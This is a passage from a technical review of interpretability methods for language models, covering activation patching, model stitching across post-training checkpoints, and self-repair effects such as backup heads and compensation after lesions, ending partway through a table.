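Patching can separate such steps when each patch is expected to produce a different answer. In the arithmetic example, replacing 21 with 22 at the depth where the model uses it should change the answer to 51, while replacing 42 with 43 a few layers later should change it to 50. If the layers all held copies of the same number, the same replacement would have the same effect at each depth. A lesion would produce a wrong answer in every case, so it couldn't distinguish a sequence of steps from a set of copies.

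## Isolating the final layers from what feeds them

Lesioning the last layers can't show whether they contain a capability, because every capability that reaches the output passes through them. Lesioning everything below them can't show this either, because it removes the input they need. A fair test changes first the final layers and then their input, holding the other fixed each time.

The test needs two conditions that differ in the capability and in little else. These can be the same prompt with and without an instruction, or the same prompt run through a model before and after training. Below, A is the condition with the capability and B is the one without it.

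### Direct and indirect effects

Split the stack after some layer $k$. Let $h$ be the states that the lower layers produce at all positions, $h_T$ the state at the last position, and $W(h)$ the sum of what the late layers then write there. The score is

$$Y(h,W)=u\cdot\mathrm{LN}(h_T+W)$$

where $u$ is again the difference between the output-matrix rows of two candidate answers. If the late layers themselves are the same in both conditions, changing their input from $h^B$ to $h^A$ has these effects:

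$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total:}\quad & Y\big(h^A,W(h^A)\big)-Y\big(h^B,W(h^B)\big)\\
\text{direct:}\quad & Y\big(h^A,W(h^B)\big)-Y\big(h^B,W(h^B)\big)\\
\text{indirect:}\quad & Y\big(h^B,W(h^A)\big)-Y\big(h^B,W(h^B)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter records the late writes in run B, inserts the lower layers' state from run A, and makes each late layer add its recorded write instead of computing a new one. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the lower layers' state from B and transfers only the late writes from A. The two effects would add up to the total without the normalisation, but they may not with it, because LN rescales the whole vector.

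If a capability is confined to the final readout, transferring the late writes should restore all of it, and transferring the early state with the late writes held fixed should restore none. But a change in the lower layers can produce similar results. For the model trained to answer in capitals, suppose the score is the logit of "ROME" minus the logit of "Rome", and training raises it from −3 to +3 by changing only the lower layers. Their direct contribution rises from −3 to −1, and the late layers, which used to add nothing, now add 4 in response to the new state. Transferring the late writes alone gives −3 + 4 = 1, which switches the answer to capitals and recovers 67% of the gap. Transferring the early state alone gives −1, and the answer remains "Rome". Both results seem to point to the late layers, even though their weights haven't changed.

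The missing step is to run the trained late layers on the untrained state. Writing $W_A$ and $W_B$ for the late layers after and before training, the change in their writes has two parts:

$$W_A(h^A)-W_B(h^B)=\big[W_A(h^B)-W_B(h^B)\big]+\big[W_A(h^A)-W_A(h^B)\big]$$

The first bracket is what the new late layers do differently with the old input, and the second is their response to the new input. Transferring recorded writes transfers both, whereas running the new layers on the old state isolates the first. In the example, that run gives −3, so the late layers contribute nothing of their own.

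The table gives the recovery that each intervention would produce in an idealised model.

| What training changed | Late writes transferred | Early state transferred, late writes fixed | Trained late layers on untrained lower layers | Untrained late layers on trained lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late layers only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower layers, which now write the answer directly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
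| Lower layers, whose new signal the old late layers turn into the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both, and neither change works alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the two conditions are prompts with and without an instruction, the late layers have the same weights in both, so the last two columns don't apply. A late mechanism would still need the lower layers to carry the instruction to it, so the direct effect would be small and the indirect effect large. The question about the spider's legs would produce the same pattern, because "spider" doesn't raise the score of "8" until later layers have used it. A small direct effect therefore shows only that the lower layers haven't yet expressed the result in terms of output tokens.

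### Model stitching

Model stitching carries out the comparisons in the last two columns. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied it to checkpoints of the same model before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained base model into an assistant. The procedure is:

1. Take two checkpoints with the same architecture that descend from the same pretrained weights.
2. Run the prompt through the embedding and the first $\ell$ layers of one checkpoint.
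3. Pass the states at every position, unchanged, to layer $\ell+1$ of the other checkpoint.
4. Finish the run with the second checkpoint's remaining layers, final normalisation and output matrix, and score the answer.
5. Repeat for other values of $\ell$, and again with the checkpoints swapped.

This is the same as patching the full state at every position from one checkpoint into the other. Within a single model, that patch must reproduce the donor's output. Here the layers above the junction have different weights, so the output can differ from the donor's, which makes the result informative.

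The main risk is that the two halves don't fit. The upper layers may read a signal from a direction that the lower layers no longer use, and the stitched model may then fail even though each half contains what the task requires. Laubrock ran several checks for this. Stitched models predicted ordinary text fluently. Taking none or all of the layers from the other checkpoint gave scores close to those of the matching original model. Activity at the tokens of the text was also very similar between checkpoints, with a similarity index of 0.97 to 0.999, where 1 means the same arrangement. That index is biased upward with so few texts, so the high values are weak evidence on their own. At the position where the answer forms, the index ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

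### Stitching and patching authorship judgments

Laubrock studied six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The first task was to judge whether a German text came from a human or an AI. There were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, and the score was the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human). The measure of performance was

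$$d'=\sqrt2\,z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

where AUC is the chance that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human one, and $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A $d'$ of 0 is chance, and a negative value means that the model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like.

Linear probes two thirds of the way through the models' layers separated the classes well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. A simple classifier on word frequencies did about as well or better, so this information was easy to find in the texts. The models' own answers reflected little of it. Many scores were near chance and some were well below it, such as −1.01 for the post-trained Qwen3 8B on newspaper segments. Post-training lowered $d'$ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56).

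In two 32-layer models, Apertus 1.5 and OLMo 2, Laubrock traced the decline on the textbook summaries to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If SFT had changed only the final readout, the upper layers would determine how well a stitched model performed.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | $d'$, Apertus | $d'$, OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
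| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base: first 8 (Apertus) or 16 (OLMo 2) | SFT | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| SFT: first 8 (Apertus) or 6 (OLMo 2) | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |

Performance depended on which model supplied the lower layers. It returned to the base level or slightly above when they came from the base model, even though every layer above them came from the SFT model. SFT layers at the bottom reduced performance to the SFT level or below, even though 24 or more base layers followed.

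Some stitched models scored outside the range of the two originals, which makes the exact depth uncertain. Apertus with only its first layer from the SFT model reached 0.73, better than either parent. As a control, Laubrock stitched the same checkpoints and tested them on factual statements that SFT had hardly affected, and almost all the scores stayed in range. That rules out general damage, but the models were far better than chance on those statements. When scores are near chance, a small disturbance can reorder many texts, so a mismatch between the stitched layers may still have distorted the authorship scores.

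The chats gave only partial support. The first 8 base layers of Apertus again restored roughly the base level, but the first 8 SFT layers did not produce the decline. The decline took the first 16, which still left the upper half of the stack unchanged.

Laubrock patched states between checkpoints at selected positions to find where in the prompt the change acted. After layer 16, replacing the states at the text's own tokens had almost no effect in either model, but replacing those at the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference. Patching in the base model's states there raised the SFT version of Apertus from −0.04 to 0.41, and patching in the SFT model's states lowered the base version from 0.43 to −0.42.

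A sweep over 12 layers gave more mixed results in the lower layers. In OLMo 2, the text states transferred none of the difference at any depth, but the states of the instruction before the text transferred up to about half of it in layers 6 to 12. In Apertus, the SFT model's text states accounted for 22% to 46% of the difference in layers 2 to 12 and none of it from layer 14 onward. SFT therefore also changed some early processing of the text or the instruction, at least in Apertus, but by the middle layers the difference was at the positions after the text.

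### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on the second task, judging statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes at the answer position separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, but the OLMo 2 base model's answers reached a $d'$ of only 0.80, and the Apertus base model's were reversed, at −0.88. SFT raised $d'$ to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, the maximum possible with 748 pairs of statements. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already gave perfect answers.

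Laubrock offers a likely reason for the errors. In both base models, a probe trained on statements without negation put negated statements in the wrong order. This would happen if the probe detected whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the word "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe put them in the right order.

Stitching base and SFT layers together placed the repair in the middle layers. On a subset of 300 pairs, OLMo 2 scored 0.63 before SFT and 3.20 after it. The repair survived with 8 base layers under SFT upper layers, where the score was 3.76, but with 16 base layers the score fell to 0.38. In Apertus, going from 8 to 16 base layers lowered the score from 4.15 to −0.94, while 12 SFT layers under 20 base layers were enough to produce the full repair. So layers 9 to 16 mattered most, with some contribution from the layers below. If the repair had been confined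 to the top layers, it would have survived with 16 base layers beneath it and disappeared when the top layers were base layers.

Patching by position showed how the information moved. The table gives the share of the repair that OLMo 2's base model gained from the SFT model's states, measured on 100 pairs.

| States replaced | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the statement | 22% | 82% | 67% | 33% |
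| After the statement | 36% | 37% | 52% | 97% |

By layer 20, replacing the state at only the last position transferred 89%. The base model's top 12 layers could therefore turn the repaired state into correct answers, which is strong evidence that those layers didn't need to change.

The models differed in where the repair began. In OLMo 2 it appeared first at the statement, even when the statement came before the question, so SFT had changed how the model encodes a negated statement before the question appears. In Apertus, the statement's states never transferred more than 23% of the repair, while the positions after it transferred 96% by layer 10. In Gemma 3 12B, 90% of the repair was at the instruction and question before the statement a third of the way through the layers. The Gemma result is less reliable because its base model put only about a quarter of its probability on "True" and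 "False" together.

Like other state patches, these show where the difference was at each depth but not which layer computed it. Laubrock notes that replacing the statement's states in all layers up to a given depth would distinguish the two, but did not run that experiment.

### Reading information before the final readout

Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changed how models read out information they already represented. "Readout" here means the whole route from the text to the answer, most of which lies below the final readout. When a question follows a text, attention carries information from the text to the question's tokens, and from those to later tokens. If training changes what these tokens attend to in layer 10, it changes the answer, even if the text's representation and the last layers stay the same.

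A training experiment supports this account. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations plus about 2,000 news articles with correct authorship labels. $d'$ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random, but fell to −0.58 on the chats. Probes on the text's tokens transferred between the original and fine-tuned models almost without loss, so the model seems to have learned to use information that was already there. It then used the same information on chats, where the signs of AI writing in news tended to indicate the wrong author. These models were not stitched, so the experiment doesn't show at which depth the fine-tuned model reads this information.

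In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured at which layers later tokens read an earlier result. A model answers two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. The experimenter fixes the first answer as "Yes" or "No" and measures how much this shifts the log-odds of the second. The experimenter then takes the "No" run and replaces the state at the first answer with the state from the "Yes" run, one layer at a time. The patch reproduces the whole shift in the lowest layers and less of it in higher layers, where later tokens have already read the original "No".

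Armstrong defines the *readout band* as the layers over which this share falls from at least 0.9 to at most 0.1. In the Qwen models, the share stayed near 1 until 35% to 65% of the way up the model, then dropped steeply. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, it began to fall at 15% to 30% and declined gradually. The band is therefore different from the motor layers, although it can extend close to them. In Llama-3.1-70B, about 0.18 of the shift still depended on reading the first answer in the final layers.

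Armstrong also tested the reader separately from its input by adding a step of fixed size along the direction that encodes "Yes" rather than "No". On some questions, the step pushed the second answer the opposite way. The share of questions where this happened rose with instruction tuning in all three pairs of models tested, from 0% to 49% in Mistral-7B, from 0% to 14% in Qwen3-4B and from 21% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B. The direction and step size came from each model separately, so the inputs weren't identical before and after tuning, and stitching would give a stricter comparison.

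### Late effects that correct the output

Some interventions in the last layers act only on the output. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how a model chooses among tools such as "get_weather" and "send_email". They averaged the state at the last prompt token over a few requests for each tool. Adding the difference between two tools' averages to the state for a new request often made the model call the second tool instead of the first. At the last layer, this switched the model's choice for 56% to 78% of the pairs they tested, depending on the model.

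Wu and colleagues tested whether steering merely raised the score of the tool's name by comparing the steering direction with one built from the output weights of the tool names. At the last layer, the output direction worked at least as well. In the middle layers of three models, the steering direction switched more calls. They then removed the part of the steering direction that lay along any of the fifteen tools' output directions and rescaled the rest. At the best middle layers, 92% to 100% of the switches remained, but at the last layer at most 2 of 210 pairs switched. The steering direction therefore acts directly on the tool names' scores at the last layer, but influences the choice of tool in another way in the middle layers.

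The last-layer version was also limited because it changed only the scores for the first token of the answer. It couldn't switch a call from "get_weather" to "get_news", since both begin with the same token. A correction confined to the output at one position will generally have this weakness. However, these results come from an experimenter's edit and don't show that the model normally chooses tools through such a correction.

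Late layers can also change how confident a model is without changing its answer. Suppose a neuron's write is perpendicular to every row of the output matrix. It adds nothing directly to any logit, but it lengthens the state, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else. If the write doubles the state's length, all the logits halve. With only two candidate tokens, a logit difference of 4 becomes 2, and the probability of the top token falls from 98% to 88%. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, described final-layer neurons that work largely in this way, which they called entropy neurons, and others that shift the output towards or away from each token's overall frequency. Patching such neurons can change the logit difference a great deal, so a late effect on the logit difference alone is poor evidence that the late layers choose the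 answer.

Instructions not to use a word are a more complicated case. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested them on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The model was given 2,500 questions that each had one natural answer, both with and without an instruction such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'". The instruction counted as a success if the model's most likely answer avoided the word.

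Rana first estimated how much each late write directly raised the forbidden word's logit, treating the final normalisation as fixed. Among questions where the word was very likely without the instruction, the last MLP added 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures, while the last attention write subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Without the instruction, the two groups had almost the same values. This pattern looks like a late correction that is too weak in failures, though part of the gap may come from earlier layers, because the last MLP's input already differs between the groups.

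In a second experiment, Rana took states at the last position from runs without the instruction and patched them into runs with it. The table gives the average change in the probability of the forbidden word, with 125 questions in each group.

| State replaced after layer | 0–17 | 20–23 | 24–25 | 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | Under 0.01 either way | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
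| Failures | Under 0.01 either way | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

A patch after the last layer must reproduce the run without the instruction, so the +0.38 there is how much the instruction had lowered the word's probability. The patch after layer 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07, so layers 26 and 27 must have produced about four fifths of the suppression again, starting from a state taken from a run without the instruction. They could do this because the instruction was still available at earlier positions. This is good evidence for a late correction in the successes, though the correction relies on lower layers to process the instruction. Transferring only the writes of layers 26 and 27 into a run without the instruction would test this further.

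In failures, the patch lowered the probability, almost fully by layer 24. Rana takes this to mean that naming the word had made the model more likely to use it. But the sign depends on which failures are in the sample. Rana drew equal numbers of questions from five ranges of initial probability, whereas 438 of the 624 failures fell in the highest range. In that range, the instruction still lowered the word's probability, by 0.19 on average. In the lowest range, which had only 62 failures, it raised the probability by 0.41. Weighting each range by its number of failures gives a rough average of +0.07 for a last-layer patch, so the sign would probably reverse. The opposite signs are a real difference between these two samples, but they don't show that most failures involve a late push towards the forbidden word.

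### One patch that transfers most of a gain

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, report a patch that works at a much earlier layer. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt the same way with or without a misleading addition, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The researchers tested Gemma-3-4B-Instruct on 300 multiple-choice questions before and after several forms of this training. One form trained the model to keep its internal activity consistent. For questions where this trained version was right and the original model chose the suggested wrong answer, patching one state from a middle layer of the trained version into the original recovered 78% of the accuracy gain.

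By definition, the untrained model scores 0% on those questions and the trained model scores 100%, so a recovery of 78% means the patched model got about 78% of them right. A patch that only made the model abandon the suggestion and guess among three other options would get about 33%. The patched state therefore seems to carry information about the right answer that the untrained upper layers can use, which is evidence against a gain confined to the final layers.

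Like any state patch, though, this one shows only where a researcher can transfer the gain, because any lower layer may have produced it. Finding where the model computes the gain would require transferring single writes or stitching the two versions of the model together at different depths.

Gautam and colleagues also steered the model along the direction that training had added, and found that blocking the shift in the state at any one of several middle layers removed almost all of the effect. This result was inevitable if the steering acted only at the last token, because anything added to that token's state at a lower layer can reach the output only through its state at higher layers. A version trained only on its output text gave the same result. Its shift had a different direction from the others but also passed through the middle layers, so training a model on its outputs doesn't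 confine the change to the layers nearest the output.

Two of the training methods changed only attention weights, so any difference in an MLP's output after this training must come from its input. Patching a late MLP's output from the trained model into the untrained one could still recover some of the gain, even though the two MLPs have identical weights.

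## When the behaviour survives the lesion: redundancy and self-repair

Suppose a researcher removes layer 20's writes and the model still answers "Rome" with almost the same confidence. This could happen because layer 20 does nothing for the task, another layer supplies the same information, later layers change their writes in response to the loss, or the lesion failed to remove the information.

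| Why the behaviour survived | What happens in the lesioned run | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Another layer carries the same information | The other copy stays as it was, and later layers read it | Lesioning both layers in one run |
| Later layers respond to the loss | Their writes change and make up part of the difference | Holding their writes at the normal values |
| The lesion was incomplete | The altered state still contains the information | Training a new probe on the altered state |

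Averaging over layers can also hide an effect. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied small models that continue number sequences even when some of the numbers are wrong. Removing four, six or all eight attention heads from one layer barely changed accuracy, and they conclude that this ability doesn't depend on any particular set of heads within a layer. But they averaged accuracy over layers. In a ten-layer model, if removing the heads from one layer cut accuracy to zero, that alone would lower the average by only a tenth.

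### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case of a capability surviving a lesion comes from GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how it performs the indirect object task. In their example, the right name is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". Three attention heads in the later layers, which they named name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three heads with averages from sentences about three unrelated people, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%.

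They then searched the damaged model for heads that now wrote the answer directly, and labelled the eight with the largest effect *backup name movers*. Before the lesion, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mainly copied "John".

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later found that the backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text too. When they gave these heads the state that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. They suggest that both groups respond to the same cue in the residual stream, and that the name movers remove this cue after acting on it. If so, lesioning the name movers leaves the cue in place, and the backups respond to it.

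A preliminary experiment by Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for whole MLP layers. The model could still do the task after losing any one MLP except the first, but it failed when all the MLPs after the first were removed. Testing the layers only one at a time would therefore have made eleven of the twelve MLPs look dispensable. As with any lesion of all the layers, removing the eleven together doesn't show how the computation is divided among them.

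### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

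They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect of its write on the top answer's logit and the total effect of replacing that write with writes from other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though a lesion removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

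Later layers partly compensated for the lesion. In one example, replacing the attention output at layer 18 increased the contribution of attention at layer 20. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less after the lesion. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

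At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the removed attention write explained 92% of the variation in the compensation. This measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the lost effect it restored. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether layer 20 replaces only the missing support for the answer or also supplies information that other layers would have taken from layer 18.

They use a small model to explain how a write with a large direct effect can have no total effect. A layer writes $x$, which normally equals the input $u$, and a later layer adds $f$, so the output is $y=x+f$. Two different rules for $f$ make the lesion $x=0$ harmless:

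$$f_{\text{erasure}}=-x,\qquad f_{\text{repair}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x=u\\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under erasure, the output is 0 with or without the lesion, because the later layer always cancels $x$. Under repair, the output is $u$ both times, because the later layer replaces what the lesion removed. The lesion doesn't change the output in either case, but the lesioned layer's write contributes to the normal output only under repair.

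### Suppression that weakens after a lesion

A model can also compensate without any component taking over the lost work. Wang and colleagues found two *negative* heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct name. McDougall and colleagues (2023) showed in *Copy Suppression* that these heads act on a token that the model already favours. In one test, they replaced the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with activity from sentences about unrelated people. The heads normally attend to "Mary" more than to "John", but after the replacement the average difference in attention was 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other.

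The negative heads therefore suppress "Mary" largely because the name movers have promoted it. Lesioning the name movers removes their support for "Mary" but also weakens this suppression, so the net loss is smaller. McDougall and colleagues report similar compensation in other models, though the details differ. In one retrained version of GPT-2 small, a head suppressed the correct name less after the lesion, but it had attended to both names equally before the lesion.

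Rushing and Nanda give a numerical example. An early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one adds $-0.7x$ in response, so together they contribute $0.3x$. If removing the early component also removes the later one's response, the logit falls by only $0.3x$, although the early component's direct effect was $x$. They call the difference of $0.7x$ *anti-erasure*.

### Several mechanisms, and a lot of noise

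The early experiments used narrow sets of prompts or removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They used resample ablation and measured

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is lost and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

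Rushing and Nanda found that many heads in the later layers of every model they tested showed self-repair on average. The repair was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens there was almost none, while on others it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a head that had been helping raised the correct token's score. They doubt that a process this irregular has one explanation.

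Part of it comes from the final normalisation, which divides the state by a scale $S$ proportional to its length. A lesion often shortens the state, so the scale falls to $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with no layers above it, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and the lesion makes $S/S'=1.02$. The logit changes by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other attention head or MLP has changed its output.

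The choice of replacement affects how often this happens. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 91% of those tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. Averaged across many heads, the normalisation offset about 30% of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure only as a rough guide. They sometimes describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

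Much of the remaining repair came from a few MLP neurons that normally pushed against the answer and did so less after the lesion. In Llama-7B, the most active of 11,008 neurons in the last MLP offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. The neurons differed between prompts, so there is no fixed set of "repair neurons" to remove in advance. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

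### Measuring a lesion as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation: later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and a lesion merely lifts that opposition. They say self-repair looks irregular because standard lesions remove different amounts of the signal on different prompts.

Their experiments use pairs of statements that differ in one fact, one true and one false, and ask the model which is which. Let a neuron have the value $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner. Let $m$ be the midpoint of these values and $\Delta=a(x')-a(x)$. If an experimenter sets the neuron to $v$, the *dose* is

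$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it doesn't distinguish the two statements.

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on a false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal that the statement is false. The dose also depends heavily on how far apart the two values are. If they were 3 and 2.8, setting the neuron to zero on the true statement would give a dose of −29.

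Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference prompts are balanced, but the dose for a particular pair can be far from 0. With resample ablation, the dose depends on the donor prompt. These standard methods therefore don't control how much of the signal the lesion removes.

### A linear law for compensation

Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each, they identified a *core* of one or two neurons that carried much of the true-or-false signal. Replacing the core's value with its partner's removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict.

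They then selected later directions whose writes raise or lower words related to truth and falsity, using only the model's weights. To measure one direction's contribution, they set the core to a chosen dose and replaced the direction's activity with its value on the partner statement. In the partner run, the core sat equally far on the other side of the midpoint. The resulting drop in the verdict's margin is the contribution $E_r$, which they describe with a straight line:

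$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what direction $r$ contributes without the core's signal, and the gain $\gamma_r$ measures how the direction's contribution changes with the dose. As the core's signal falls, a direction with positive gain, called a *relay*, contributes less, while one with negative gain, called a *counterweight*, contributes more. In one example from Gemma, a counterweight's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the dose changed.

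Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, with one gain for both kinds of statement but a separate constant for each. They then tested the lines at held-out doses of +½ and −½. The median error was at most 9% of each direction's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

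The results are good evidence that compensation changes smoothly with the amount of signal removed. They are weaker evidence that the opposition was present all along, because the way $E_r$ compares paired runs can make compensation that switches on at a threshold look linear. For the neuron with values 3 and 1, suppose a later unit writes $\max(0,\,2-\text{core})$ in favour of "true". On a true statement, this unit outputs zero until the core falls below 2.

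| Dose | Core, true statement | Core, partner | Unit, true statement | Unit, partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| +½ | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −½ | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The last column, which determines $E_r$, is exactly linear with a negative gain. Yet the lesion did recruit a silent unit on the true statement. The held-out doses would reveal a switch far from the midpoint, but not this one. Plotting each unit's activity separately for each kind of statement would help settle the question.

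The term "counterweight" can also be misleading. A direction with $\text{own}_r=2$ and $\gamma_r=-1$ is a counterweight by definition, but it contributes +1 toward the answer in the intact model and +2 at the midpoint. So the negative gains in GPT-2 don't by themselves show that every backup head had been opposing the answer.

The law describes how much a component responds, while Rushing and Nanda asked what causes the response. A negative gain could come from a negative head that stops suppressing a name, a neuron that stops erasing it or a backup that copies it. The law also describes averages over hundreds of statement pairs, so it doesn't yet explain the variation between individual tokens. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. Rushing and Nanda's figure is larger, but the two are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues replaced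 the core with values from matched statements, which may not shorten the state as other lesions do.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the four larger models on only one task and measured only one answer position. They selected directions with readable links to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ for other directions. The law covers doses between −1 and +1, and the response levels off beyond −1. Zero ablation can easily fall outside that range.

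### Layers that partly reverse the one before

Layers can partly oppose each other even in a model without lesions. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the writes of different layers across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to write in opposing directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two such writes have equal length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and, on average, absent between layers further apart.

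GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so it can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. In OLMo 7B, whose training checkpoints are public, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. Models therefore learn the pattern during training, and it is not an automatic result of stacking layers.

To test whether a layer responds directly to the one before, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's write up or down. The next layer's opposition increased almost linearly with the size of the write. When they removed the write entirely, the next layer often wrote in the *same* direction as the missing one, especially in the lower layers. They caution that complete removal creates a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and that this compensation may have a separate cause.

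The next layer doesn't weaken everything equally. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how its write changes when its input changes slightly. If an earlier layer writes $v$ and $Jv=cv$, the amount that remains after the next layer is

$$v+Jv=(1+c)v$$

Patrawala and colleagues looked at the fifty directions most strongly present in the earlier write, which together accounted for just over 15% of its variance. For these directions, $c$ clustered around −1, where the next layer cancels the content completely, and 0.5, where it strengthens the content by half. They suggest that one layer writes several possible interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the final "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write several number scales and the next might remove all but one. They did not test this directly.

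If layer 21 cancels some of what layer 20 writes, lesioning layer 20 also changes what layer 21 writes. Removing content that layer 21 would have cancelled may have little effect on the final state, even if layer 21 used that content to determine what to keep. Lesioning layer 21 instead can leave unwanted content in the stream, so some of the damage may come from not removing what layer 20 wrote.

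Self-repair can make a single-layer sweep overstate the importance of the last layers. Many later layers can compensate for a lesion low in the stack, but only the final normalisation can compensate for a lesion to the last layer. A larger loss from lesioning the last layers is therefore weak evidence that they do more of the computation.

### When every patch works and no lesion does

Patches and lesions can also disagree in a model with no self-repair at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers a model whose components add independently to one score. The model answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. Let $\alpha_i$ be component $i$'s activity and $\beta_i$ its weight in the score. Replacing the component's value in the recipient (R) with its value in the donor (D) and setting it to zero change the score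 by different amounts:

$$\text{patch: } \beta_i(\alpha_i^D-\alpha_i^R),\qquad \text{lesion: } -\beta_i\alpha_i^R$$

The patch's effect depends on the difference between the component's values in the two runs, whereas the lesion's effect depends only on its value in the recipient. In Khemais's example, every component has a weight of 1, and its value is 1 in the donor and −0.5 in the recipient. The recipient's score is −1. With three components, the results are as follows.

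| Intervention on the recipient | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | B |
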